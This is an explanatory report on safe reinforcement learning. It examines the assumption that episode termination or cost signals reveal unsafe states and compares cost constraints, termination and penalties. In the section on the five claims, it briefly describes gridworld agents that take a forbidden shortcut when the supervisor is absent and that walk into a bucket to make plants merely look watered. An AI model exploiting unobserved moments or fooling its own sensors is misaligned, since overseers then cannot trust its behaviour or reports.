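# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: the assumption that unsafe states are revealed by termination or cost signals

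## What the assumption says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In safe reinforcement learning, there are also things the agent should never do, or do only rarely, however much reward they bring. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. If the arm is free to try anything, it may damage itself or the plant around it, or injure people working nearby.

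An unsafe state is one that the designer wants the agent to enter rarely or never. To avoid such states, the agent needs some way to recognise them. Most research in the field assumes that when the agent enters an unsafe state, the environment either ends the episode or issues a cost.

### States, policies and episodes

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

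Island Navigation, a small test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), is a convenient example. A robot stands on an island drawn as a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The state is the robot's position, and the actions are moves left, right, up and down. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal cell gives +50, so a twelve-step route earns 38 and a twenty-step route earns 30. If the robot enters the water, it breaks and the run, called an episode, ends. The environment then puts the robot back at the start.

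At first the agent doesn't know the transition rule or where the rewards are, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. The simplest forms of exploration choose some actions at random. On an island, random steps eventually lead into the water.

An episode of Island Navigation ends when the robot reaches the goal, enters the water, or runs out of time at step 100. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), which describes a widely used programming interface for such environments, distinguishes termination, when an episode ends because of the state reached, from truncation, when it ends at a time limit. Its example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent may cross the line on course for a crash, because nothing after the line counts. If it is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

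### Costs and constraints

An MDP has a single number for judging behaviour. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second, the cost, which is separate from the reward and usually takes the value 1 on a step with a safety violation and 0 on any other. Eitan Altman set out the theory in 1999, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call it the prevalent formalism of the field. With reward $r$, cost $c$ and a threshold $d$ that the designer chooses, the problem is

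$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The agent maximises expected reward among policies whose expected total cost is at most $d$. On the island, the natural cost is 1 for a water cell and 0 for land. Since the episode ends when the robot first enters water, its total cost is either 0 or 1, and the expected total cost (ignoring the discount) is the probability of drowning. A threshold of $d = 0.01$ therefore allows an average of one broken robot per hundred episodes. If episodes continue after a violation, the total cost is the number of steps spent in danger.

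This constraint applies on average, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes go very badly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list stricter versions, such as a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or a limit on the cost of every single step. All seven formulations they compare include either a cost function or a set of unsafe states, so none can represent a danger that the cost function or the set leaves out.

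Researchers also differ on when the constraint must hold. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes general safe reinforcement learning, which requires a safe final policy, from safe exploration, which also requires every policy used during training to be safe.

### The assumption, and when its information arrives

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its preliminaries that a learner can identify unsafe states "either through the termination of an episode or via the cost signal", and cites this as common practice. This report calls this the identifiability assumption, and calls anything the learner receives that marks a state, action or episode as unsafe a safety signal.

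Mani and colleagues use "unsafe" for states one aims to avoid, and their instances are the sink states of an MDP (states with no way out) and the cost-inducing states of a CMDP. If "unsafe" meant only these states, the assumption would be true by definition, since cost-inducing states induce costs. It becomes a claim about the world only when someone has an idea of danger that does not depend on the signal. For example, a robot's owner does not want the robot broken, whether or not the software logs the break.

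Even where the assumption is true, the learner gets a label for a state only after entering it. The robot finds out that a cell is water by breaking in it. Suppose two islands differ in only one cell, which is water on the first island and land on the second, and the robot cannot see the difference from outside. Its observations are the same on both islands until it steps on that cell, so an agent that would discover the land on the second island would break in the water on the first. A better learning rule can only reduce the number of later entries, by remembering the cell or by generalising from it to others that look alike.

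Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, call this a fundamental obstacle and illustrate it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one with unboundedly good results and one with unboundedly bad results, and cannot tell which is which. It can only guess, so any guarantee of good behaviour needs a further assumption. They also point out that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions treats errors as recoverable, for instance because the environment resets after each episode. This is true in a simulator, where the first entry into an unsafe state uses only a little computing time. For a physical robot, the first entry may be the harm the designer wanted to avoid.

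### Four assumptions that give the learner more, or something else

Some methods avoid the first entry into an unsafe state by making other assumptions. These assumptions are easy to confuse with identifiability, and a safety guarantee usually depends on at least one of them.

The most direct way to identify unsafe states is to know them in advance. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) assume a labelling function that returns 1 for any state and action with some chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step. In Frozen Lake, a gridworld with holes in the ice, this amounts to a list of the moves that can end in a hole. They argue that engineers can often write such a list without knowing the environment's dynamics, which is plausible for holes in ice but less so for a busy street.

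Knowing the cost function is close to knowing the set of unsafe states, and the two are equivalent if the cost is 0 or 1 and depends only on the state. The cost function is used a little differently, though. *ActSafe* (2024) treats the cost as known and the dynamics as unknown, so the agent can compute the cost of states it has only predicted. For example, it knows beforehand that a collision has a cost of 1, but it still has to learn whether braking now will prevent one.

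In the reverse case, the dynamics are known but the danger is not. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a rover on Mars that can predict where each move will take it but not which ground is safe. The rover cannot certify any state at first, so they assume a starting set that the designer knows to be safe. The rover expands this set using a safety margin, a graded measurement of how far a state is from being unsafe. They also assume a known limit on how fast the margin changes with distance. If that limit is one unit per metre, and the rover is confident that the margin at some spot exceeds the safety threshold by three units, all ground within three metres is safe. The rover enters new ground only if it can also get back, and with high probability it never enters an unsafe state.

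A yes-or-no signal does not support this reasoning, because knowing that one cell is safe puts no limit on how bad the next cell is. Leike and colleagues also give their island robot a safety margin, its distance to the nearest water counted in moves. One move changes that distance by at most one, so a robot two cells from the water can try any action without entering the water. This makes Island Navigation easier to explore safely than it would be if the end of the episode were the only warning.

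The remaining assumption is that a baseline policy is available, meaning one known before training to satisfy the safety constraint. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, say that work requiring zero violations throughout learning typically assumes this policy and its costs are known, and they suggest a cautious rule-based driving controller as an example. Without this knowledge, their method incurs some violation, but the total stops growing with the number of episodes. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the baseline as a fallback. Their agent adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come, and hands control to the baseline when the sum reaches the threshold.

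A method with a baseline policy still needs the identifiability assumption. Wendl and colleagues track a sum of costs, and Li and colleagues guarantee a constraint on costs. If the robot does damage that the cost function omits, the sum does not change and the guarantee still formally holds.

### Five claims in one sentence

The identifiability assumption consists of five claims: the set of unsafe states is well defined, every entry into that set produces a signal, the signal is immediate, the signal is correct, and the learner can tell the signal from other events. Each claim can be false while the other four are true.

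A well-defined set of unsafe states needs a boundary. The edge of a body of water is clear, but a car overtaking a cyclist may leave two metres, one metre or forty centimetres, and it is not obvious which of these gaps are unsafe. Mani and colleagues concede that they do not consider degrees of safety and that defining harm in real settings involves "substantial nuance". They also mention a state at the start of a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. If the agent can neither stop nor turn back, that starting state is unrecoverable, meaning that every policy from it ends in an unsafe state. The designer has to decide whether unrecoverable states belong to the set, because a signal at the end of the track does not determine whether the start should count as unsafe.

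Even when the boundary between safe and unsafe states is clear, an agent can enter an unsafe state without receiving a signal. This happens half the time in Absent Supervisor, a gridworld built by Leike and colleagues. Stepping on a shortcut tile brings a punishment of −30 if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The designer objects to the shortcut equally in both cases, so when the supervisor is away, the tile is an unsignalled unsafe state, one whose entry produces neither termination nor cost. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) starts from the extreme case, in which a yes-or-no safety function exists but is latent, and the learner has to approximate it without ever classifying an unsafe state as safe.

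The CMDP notation assumes that costs are immediate, since the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ has the same time index as the state and action that caused it. If the island robot survives its contact with the water but its motor shorts five moves later, the episode ends on dry land. A learner that attributes the ending to the last state will avoid a harmless cell and have no reason to avoid the water.

A signal can be inaccurate even when its coverage is complete. In another of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for every plant that looks watered. If it walks into a bucket, all the plants look watered. The sensor still reports at every step, but the report is false. In the data this can look just like a missing signal, but fixing it takes a better detector rather than an additional one. Some errors are much milder. Both Li and colleagues and Murali and colleagues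 allow random noise that averages out to zero over repeated readings. The error from the bucket does not average out, and the agent can cause it by its own actions.

Termination most often breaks the last claim, that the learner can tell a safety signal from other events. Towers and colleagues note that termination typically represents either success or failure. On the island, the goal and the water both terminate the episode, so a learner that treated every termination as danger would avoid the goal. Time limits cause a similar problem. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not clearly separate them from termination, and Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common mistake to treat the two alike. To an agent that does not know how much time remains, a timeout looks like a termination that happens at random. If the agent spends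 a whole episode of $T$ steps in one state, the chance of termination there appears to be $1/T$ per step. Suppose a robot shuffles between two inland cells until the episode times out at step 100, which is close to what Mani and colleagues observed in agents without safety information. If the learner treats every ending as a violation, it will mark one of the safest cells on the island as unsafe. A separate cost signal avoids this confusion, as long as the designer has written a cost for the danger in question.

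Everyday cases of the five claims:

| Claim | A case in which it holds | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The set of unsafe states is well defined | A chess clock has run out or it has not | A delivery robot passes "too close" for one pedestrian and at a normal distance for another |
| Every entry produces a signal | A shop's door chime rings whenever anyone comes in | A robot vacuum scratches a table leg without pressing its bumper switch |
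| The signal is immediate | A fuse blows at the moment of the short circuit | An overwatered houseplant wilts a week later |
| The signal is correct | A working fridge thermometer shows 12 °C when the fridge is at 12 °C | A smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast |
| The learner can tell the signal from other events | A car has one warning light for the brakes and another for low fuel | A phone switches off, and its owner cannot tell overheating from a flat battery |

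## Why most safe reinforcement learning research makes this assumption

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning seldom argue for these five claims, because the claims are built into the mathematical model, the simulator and the scoring method. A researcher who adopts all three accepts the claims without having to state them.

### How the signal became a cost

Early work marked danger in several ways. In 2005 Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki added "error states" to the MDP, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter, and defined a policy's risk as the probability of entering one. In 2008 Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues instead used the reward in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calling a transition fatal if its reward fell below a fixed threshold.

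Their test case was a simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. With fuel $f$ between 0 and 1 and humming $h$, the reward for reaching a state is

$$r = 4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2 ,$$

and the threshold is −1. At half fuel, a humming level of 8 gives a reward of about −1.5, which is fatal.

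Many states in this simulation look safe but are already unrecoverable. At each step the agent can raise, keep or lower the fuel by 0.05, and the humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level. At $f = 0.9$ and $h = 6$ the reward is about 1.9, well above the optimal policy's average of 1.17. But all three actions lead to a reward below −1 on the next step, so the state is unrecoverable even though the threshold does not mark it. Hans and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow an action if a cautious backup controller then took over. They write that such a function can hardly be specified in advance. The agent learns the function entirely from rewards, so the agent can only learn about damage that lowers the reward.

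By 2017 the signal had become a separate cost. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues divided the states into safe and unsafe ones and gave the agent a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe one. The paper reporting these experiments is one of three that Mani and colleagues cite when they call the identifiability assumption common practice. The others are *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) and a 2022 paper by Sootla and colleagues on a method called Sauté RL.

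All three papers use a cost. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm reads a reward and a cost from the environment at every step. Their episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the end of an episode carries no information about safety. Sauté RL subtracts each cost from a budget and includes the remaining budget in the agent's state. An agent trained this way needs the cost signal even after it has stopped learning.

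There is less support for treating termination as a signal of unsafe states. Termination appears in one task from Achiam and colleagues, in which a four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs. Each bomb has a cost of 1. A fall ends the episode and subtracts 10 from the reward, but has no cost. The constraint allows an average cost of 0.2 per episode, so a robot that fell in every episode could still satisfy it.

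### A cost has the same form as a reward

The definition of a CMDP includes a cost function alongside the reward and the transition rule. If the state space is finite and the whole model is known, linear programming finds the best policy, with the cost function as one of its inputs. A learning agent isn't given this model, but it can sample the cost at each step just as it samples the reward.

This makes most of the existing machinery reusable. An algorithm that predicts future reward can predict future cost if the programmer swaps one column of data for another, and Stooke and colleagues train one predictor for each. If both use the same discount factor, the two totals also combine into one:

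$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, the right-hand side is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A Lagrangian method raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the threshold $d$ and lowers it, never below zero, while the average cost is under $d$. Wachi and colleagues cite this close fit with reward as one reason the standard CMDP constraint is popular. About half of the works in their survey use it.

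The alternatives need the same kind of input. These are the seven formulations in the survey:

| What the constraint limits | What the problem takes as given |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost of an episode | Cost function |
| Expected number of steps in unsafe states, with later steps discounted | Set of unsafe states |
| Probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode | Set of unsafe states |
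| Expected cost of each step, with a threshold that can change over time | Cost function |
| Total cost of an episode, with probability 1 | Cost function |
| Cost of each step, with probability 1 and a fixed threshold | Cost function |
| Cost of each step, with probability 1 and a threshold that can change over time, such as a speed limit along a road | Cost function |

Wachi and colleagues also prove relationships between these problems that let a researcher move from one formulation to another. For example, the probability of entering the unsafe set at least once is never larger than the expected number of steps in it, so a robot that spends an average of 0.01 steps per episode in unsafe states has at most a 1% chance of entering one during an episode.

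Existing software also makes this assumption easier to adopt. Wachi and colleagues advise that the easiest way to start is with widely used open-source libraries, whose algorithms mostly limit total cost, either on average or with probability 1.

### Simulators supply the cost for free

A simulator has to track the position of every object to move it, so a designer can add a cost signal with a few lines of code. The best-known example of a simulated benchmark with cost signals is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls it one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field.

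*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes a benchmark in which a simulated robot crosses a floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The floor can contain hazards (circles that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. At every step, the program checks for each kind of forbidden interaction and, by default, returns a cost of 1 if it has happened and 0 otherwise. It then combines these into a single cost, which is 1 if the robot did anything unsafe.

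A hazard has no physical effect. The robot can sense where the circle is and drive across it, and the only consequence is the cost. The boundaries in one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks work the same way. A robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs a cost whenever its horizontal coordinate passes a limit, though there is no wall there. In tasks like these, the cost defines the danger, so the identifiability assumption cannot be false.

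The assumption that termination or cost signals reveal unsafe states can be false even in a standard test of safe exploration. Ray and colleagues intend the vases in Safety Gym to represent fragile objects, so hitting one can be considered unsafe. Yet at level 1 of the goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, the floor has eight hazards and one vase, and hitting the vase produces no cost signal, according to the *Goal* page. At level 2 there are ten hazards and ten vases, and the robot has to avoid both. The original Safety Gym made the same exception for the single vase at level 1 and for a single pillar in the box-pushing task.

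*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added tasks, including some in which a robot should move fast but stay under a speed limit. The benchmark's *Safe Velocity* page sets the limit at half the top speed of an agent trained for a million steps with an ordinary, unconstrained algorithm. This is a convenient way to make reward and safety conflict, but it has little to do with the speed at which a robot would hurt anyone. Between two versions of the benchmark, the limit for a one-legged hopper roughly doubled, while the limit for the simulated humanoid fell from about 2.35 to 1.41, so a humanoid moving at a speed of 2 counted as safe in the earlier version and unsafe in the later one.

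Locomotion tasks usually signal a fall by termination. In Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the one-legged robot starts with its torso at a height of about 1.25. The episode ends if the torso drops to 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction, and otherwise stops at 1,000 steps. The program checks only whether a few numbers are within the range that the designer has labelled "healthy", and one setting turns the check off. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* tells users who load a different robot to set this range to suit its height. Otherwise, episodes may end while the robot is standing, or continue until the time limit while it lies on the floor.

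Other tools similarly rely on the user to define what is unsafe. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) extends the usual programming interface so that users can specify constraints. The *Cost Function* page in the documentation for MASA, a software library, describes a cost as a function of labels attached to each state, with no dependence on anything hidden.

### Researchers compare methods by counting violations

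Before OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* in 2019, papers used different environments and measures of safety. Some compared graphs of cost during training and preferred the method with fewer spikes, while others counted every entry into an undesired state. OpenAI presented Safety Gym as a standardised way to compare how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while learning.

Ray and colleagues score each method on the reward its final policy earns, the cost that policy incurs, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means the average training episode exactly met the limit. They rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it.

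Which method ranks higher can therefore depend on the labels. Averaged over the 18 constrained environments, Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization earned more than three times as much reward as a Lagrangian method. But it exceeded the cost limit by 59% as much as an unconstrained agent did, compared with 3% for the Lagrangian method, so the Lagrangian method was clearly better on this ranking. The order might have changed with a different list of unsafe contacts.

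Mani and colleagues compare methods in the same way on a task where a robot hand turns a pen. They count a violation each time the hand drops the pen, which requires a rule for detecting drops. They report about 6,700 drops during training for constrained policy optimization and 4,800 when they add their own method to it.

Experimenters need safety labels to score an agent, but the learner doesn't have to see them. AI Safety Gridworlds, by Leike and colleagues, scores agents with a performance function that is hidden from them. Once a benchmark computes a cost at every step, however, passing it to the learner takes no extra work, and Safety Gym returns it along with the next observation and the reward.

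### Avoiding danger and specifying it are separate problems

Ray and colleagues also defend the choice on principle, arguing that designers should specify safety separately from the task because making a system safe in practice means keeping it away from hazards, and safety engineers already write requirements this way. In Safety Gym, the environment supplies the cost of each state, the algorithm determines what kind of constraint to apply, and the human designer picks the threshold. Researchers can then improve the algorithm without deciding what counts as dangerous.

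Some definitions of safety don't need a cost signal. Moldovan and Abbeel, for example, treat an agent as safe if it can always get back to where it has been. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

Ray and colleagues also address the objection that a designer who can write a bad reward function can also write a bad cost function, for instance by forgetting to penalise something harmful. Constraints would then only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and they conjecture that costs will be easier to learn and reuse. For example, a cost for striking a person still applies when the product being assembled changes, though the old reward may become useless.

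The reply is reasonable as a research plan, but it means the safety of the whole system depends on someone else successfully producing the cost function.

### The assumption in recent work

Several of the recent papers described earlier, by Mani and colleagues (2025), Li and colleagues (2026), and Wendl and colleagues (2026), still assume that the learner receives a cost or equivalent signal. The 2025 work on approximating safety feedback is an exception.

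Wachi and colleagues use the phrase "without loss of generality" about cost only when they assume that it lies between 0 and 1. That assumption excludes no cases, because a designer can rescale a cost of 0 to 500 and its threshold together. The phrase would be wrong for the assumption that a cost exists, because this excludes cases such as a robot that scratches furniture when nothing records the scratches. Adding a cost for the scratches gives the learner information it did not have before.

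### When the assumption is reasonable

For many machines, the failures that matter most are easy to measure. Engineers often already monitor a turbine's vibration, a walking robot's tilt or the force of a collision for other reasons. If these measurements cover the damage the owner cares about, the assumption fits the machine well.

This assumption also requires less than knowing the unsafe states beforehand. A warehouse manager may have no map of the slippery patches on the floor, but a tilt sensor in the robot can still report every fall. A map would let the manager program a warning for each patch, but the sensor works without one. Stooke and colleagues motivate their work similarly, using the example of wear on a robot's parts, which a designer may be unable to prevent by ruling out particular states or actions in advance. The agent then has to learn to limit the wear from a cost signal.

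There is also a case for solving the easier problem first. An agent that keeps hitting pillars when every collision produces a cost signal is unlikely to do better without that signal. Work on known costs will remain useful if better ways of detecting danger appear, because the same algorithms can use the signals those methods produce.

This argument is harder to apply to the setting for which Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym. They expect that simulators will be too crude for some problems, especially those involving people, and that developers will then train agents directly in the real world, where no program already tracks the position of every object. A robot that brushes against a vase there receives a cost only if someone has fitted a sensor that detects the contact and decided that touching the vase should incur a cost.

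## Choosing between termination, cost and penalty

A program that detects an unsafe state can end the episode, subtract a penalty from the reward, or report a separate cost. These options can lead an agent to different policies, even though they seem to convey the same information.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until the episode ends, with no discounting. The safe route to its goal takes 20 steps and earns −20. A hazard one step from the start also ends the episode. Without an added penalty, walking into the hazard earns −1, so the best policy is to do it immediately. With a penalty $p$ for the hazard, walking into it earns $-1-p$, and the safe route is better only if $p$ is above 19.

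If there is also a shortcut that takes 10 steps but has a 10% chance of ending in the hazard instead of at the goal, it earns $-10-0.1p$ on average. The penalty $p$ must then be above 100 for the robot to avoid the shortcut.

| Penalty | Safe route | Shortcut | Straight into the hazard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −10 | −1 | Hazard |
| 50 | −20 | −15 | −51 | Shortcut |
| 150 | −20 | −25 | −151 | Safe route |

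If a designer chose a penalty of 50 after testing the robot only next to the hazard, the robot would fail in one episode out of ten. A penalty rules out a risky route only if it exceeds the number of steps saved divided by the added chance of failure. If the shortcut had only a 1% chance of failure, the penalty would have to be above 1,000.

If the hazard has a cost of 1, the designer doesn't have to work this out, because the budget $d$ is the acceptable probability of ending in the hazard, as with drowning on the island. A budget of 0.1 permits the shortcut in every episode, a budget of 0.05 permits it in half of them, and a budget of 0 rules it out.

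### Ending the episode

Whether termination deters an agent depends on the reward it would get by continuing. If the robot received +1 per step, it would have a reason to avoid the hazard, because termination would stop its rewards. In Island Navigation, the effect depends on whether the robot knows about the goal, which is worth 50. If it does, it loses a lot by drowning. If it hasn't found the goal, it loses 1 by drowning on its first move but 100 by wandering until the time limit.

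Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, deal with this by attaching a reward to the termination itself. In their early-terminated MDP, or ET-MDP, the program adds up the cost $b$ during an episode. While $b$ is within the budget $d$, everything works as in the original problem. Once $b$ exceeds $d$, the agent moves to an extra absorbing state, which it cannot leave, and receives a termination reward $r_e$:

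$$r'(s,b,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } b\le d,\\ r_e & \text{if } b>d.\end{cases}$$

An early terminated MDP (ET-MDP) ends the episode when the agent violates the constraint and gives it a final reward $r_e$. If $r_e is low enough, the optimal policy of the ET-MDP is provably also optimal for the original constrained problem. A policy that respects the constraint earns the same reward in both problems because it never triggers termination. If a policy breaks the constraint, it earns only the reward collected up to that point plus $r_e$, which is less than the best safe policy earns when $r_e$ is low enough. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore solve the problem without handling a constraint.

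The proof covers deterministic transitions, where a policy either breaks the constraint or doesn't. When transitions are random, a cost budget and a termination reward can lead to different policies. In the route example, a budget of 0.1 on the expected cost allows the shortcut, but a termination reward below −100 rules it out, so the robot takes 20 steps when the designer would have accepted 10.

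Termination can also save training time, because the agent doesn't have to learn its way around unsafe states. Sun and colleagues measure this by regret, the reward an algorithm loses while learning compared with the optimal policy. They consider the case where the agent can never leave the unsafe set once it has entered. With $|S|$ states, of which $|S_c|$ are unsafe, the ratio of worst-case regret without termination to worst-case regret with it is at least

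$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}.$$

If 40 of 100 states are unsafe, termination merges those 40 into one, which leaves 61 to learn about and gives a ratio of $100/61$, or about 1.6. The ratio compares two worst cases, which may come from different problems, so the saving on a particular task may not be 1.6-fold. It also leaves out the steps saved by stopping episodes early.

The practical benefit of termination can be much larger. Sun and colleagues trained a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid to move forward without the usual bonus for staying upright. Both algorithms they tried learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but neither did when the episode continued after a fall.

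The main drawback of termination is that the agent visits few states, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. An agent that starts in the middle of a maze and stops whenever it touches lava rarely gets far from the middle, so it learns little about the rest. They use a recurrent network to summarise the agent's last few steps, and find that this helps the agent generalise to places it has seldom seen. On a hard maze, this method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 2 for the standard algorithm TD3 and none for constrained policy optimization.

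Some tasks are impossible if the first violation ends the episode. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that starts inside a rectangle, incurs a cost each time it crosses the border, and has a budget for one crossing. Their experiments usually simplified such problems by setting the budget to zero, which worked well on standard benchmarks. That would fail in the rectangle example because an agent whose episodes end at the border never learns how to behave outside.

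Termination also gives an agent no practice at recovering. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation under more than 60 constraints, including limits on the torque and speed of each joint. With so many limits, an untrained robot is nearly always breaking one of them, and the ET-MDP method earned a reward of zero. They replaced certain termination with a probability that grows with the size of the violation:

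$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is how far the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that limit. If $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25 and the robot exceeds its torque limit by half of $c_i^{\max}$, $\delta$ is 0.125, and the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 0.875. The simulated robot keeps moving, because the "termination" affects only the calculation of its reward. A smaller violation reduces the reward less than a larger one, so the robot can learn which way leads back to safety.

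This version earned a reward of about 683 and violated the torque limit 0.5% of the time, while a method that used penalties earned 593 and violated it 8% of the time. However, it needs a measurement of how large each violation is, and it needs non-negative rewards. If the agent received −1 per step, scaling down future rewards would make violations attractive.

With a gentler signal, some violations remain worthwhile. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which applies the method to a robot for work on the moon, notes that the optimal policy will generally accept a few small violations in exchange for better performance. Setting $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 makes such violations less attractive, because one as large as the recent maximum then eliminates all later reward, though a smaller one still removes only part of it. Chane-Sane and colleagues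 set it to 1 for collisions of the knees and body and for excessive foot forces, and raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most other limits.

### How large a penalty has to be

Designers often set the size of a penalty by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty is guaranteed to work. For any penalty above some threshold $p^\star$, every policy that is optimal for the penalised problem avoids failure, and is also optimal among the policies that avoid failure.

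The theorem has several conditions. The dynamics are deterministic and the reward is bounded. The agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever, and the designer accepts no failures at all. There must also be a limit $T$ on how many steps an agent in an unrecoverable state can postpone failure. With discount factor $\gamma$, a sufficient threshold is

$$p^\star=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

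The first term in the brackets is the most reward an agent could collect on its way to failure, where $R_U$ is the highest reward per step in unrecoverable states. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for a step that leads to or stays in such a state, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that keeps failure avoidable. $V_{\min}$ is the value of the worst state from which the agent can still stay safe. If this value is very negative, as when the safe route is long and its rewards are negative, the penalty has to be larger.

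The factor $1/\gamma^{T}$ often matters most, because a penalty that arrives $T$ steps after the decisive mistake is discounted to $\gamma^T$ of its size. With $\gamma=0.9$, a delay of 10 steps nearly triples the penalty required, and a delay of 50 steps multiplies it by about 194. With $\gamma=0.99$, a delay of 50 steps multiplies it by only 1.65. However, if every step has a negative reward, raising the discount factor also gives more weight to the negative rewards along the long safe route.

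Massiani and colleagues illustrate the delay with a robot on a shelf, which earns a negative reward while it drives and a positive one while it falls off. The longer the fall, the more reward the penalty for hitting the ground has to offset. Penalising the robot for going over the edge would be easier. In general, they recommend that if one unrecoverable state leads to another, the penalty should go on the earlier one.

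The penalty needed also depends on the reward function. In one simulation, a satellite has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns a reward only at the correct orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near the correct distance, regardless of its speed, the penalty has to be at least 111, because the satellite can collect that reward even while heading for a crash.

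Penalties work much less well when the designer accepts some risk. In the route example, a penalty between 10 and 100 makes the robot always take the shortcut, and a penalty above 100 makes it never take it. At exactly 100 the two routes tie, so every mixture of them is optimal. A designer with a risk budget of 0.05 wants the robot to take the shortcut half the time, but no penalty makes that the only optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to problems with a non-zero risk budget.

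An enormous penalty is safe in theory, but it makes learning harder. A trip along the shortcut earns either −10 or $-10-p$, so with a penalty of 1,000 the returns have a standard deviation of 300, while the two routes differ by only 10 steps. *CSPO* (2026) similarly warns that large penalty coefficients can make updates noisier and policies too cautious. It adds that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess cost, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. Sun and colleagues, whose theorem allows any sufficiently low termination reward, used −10 in their mazes and −1 elsewhere because lower values made the agent overcautious. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether a finite penalty is still guaranteed to work when a neural network approximates the values.

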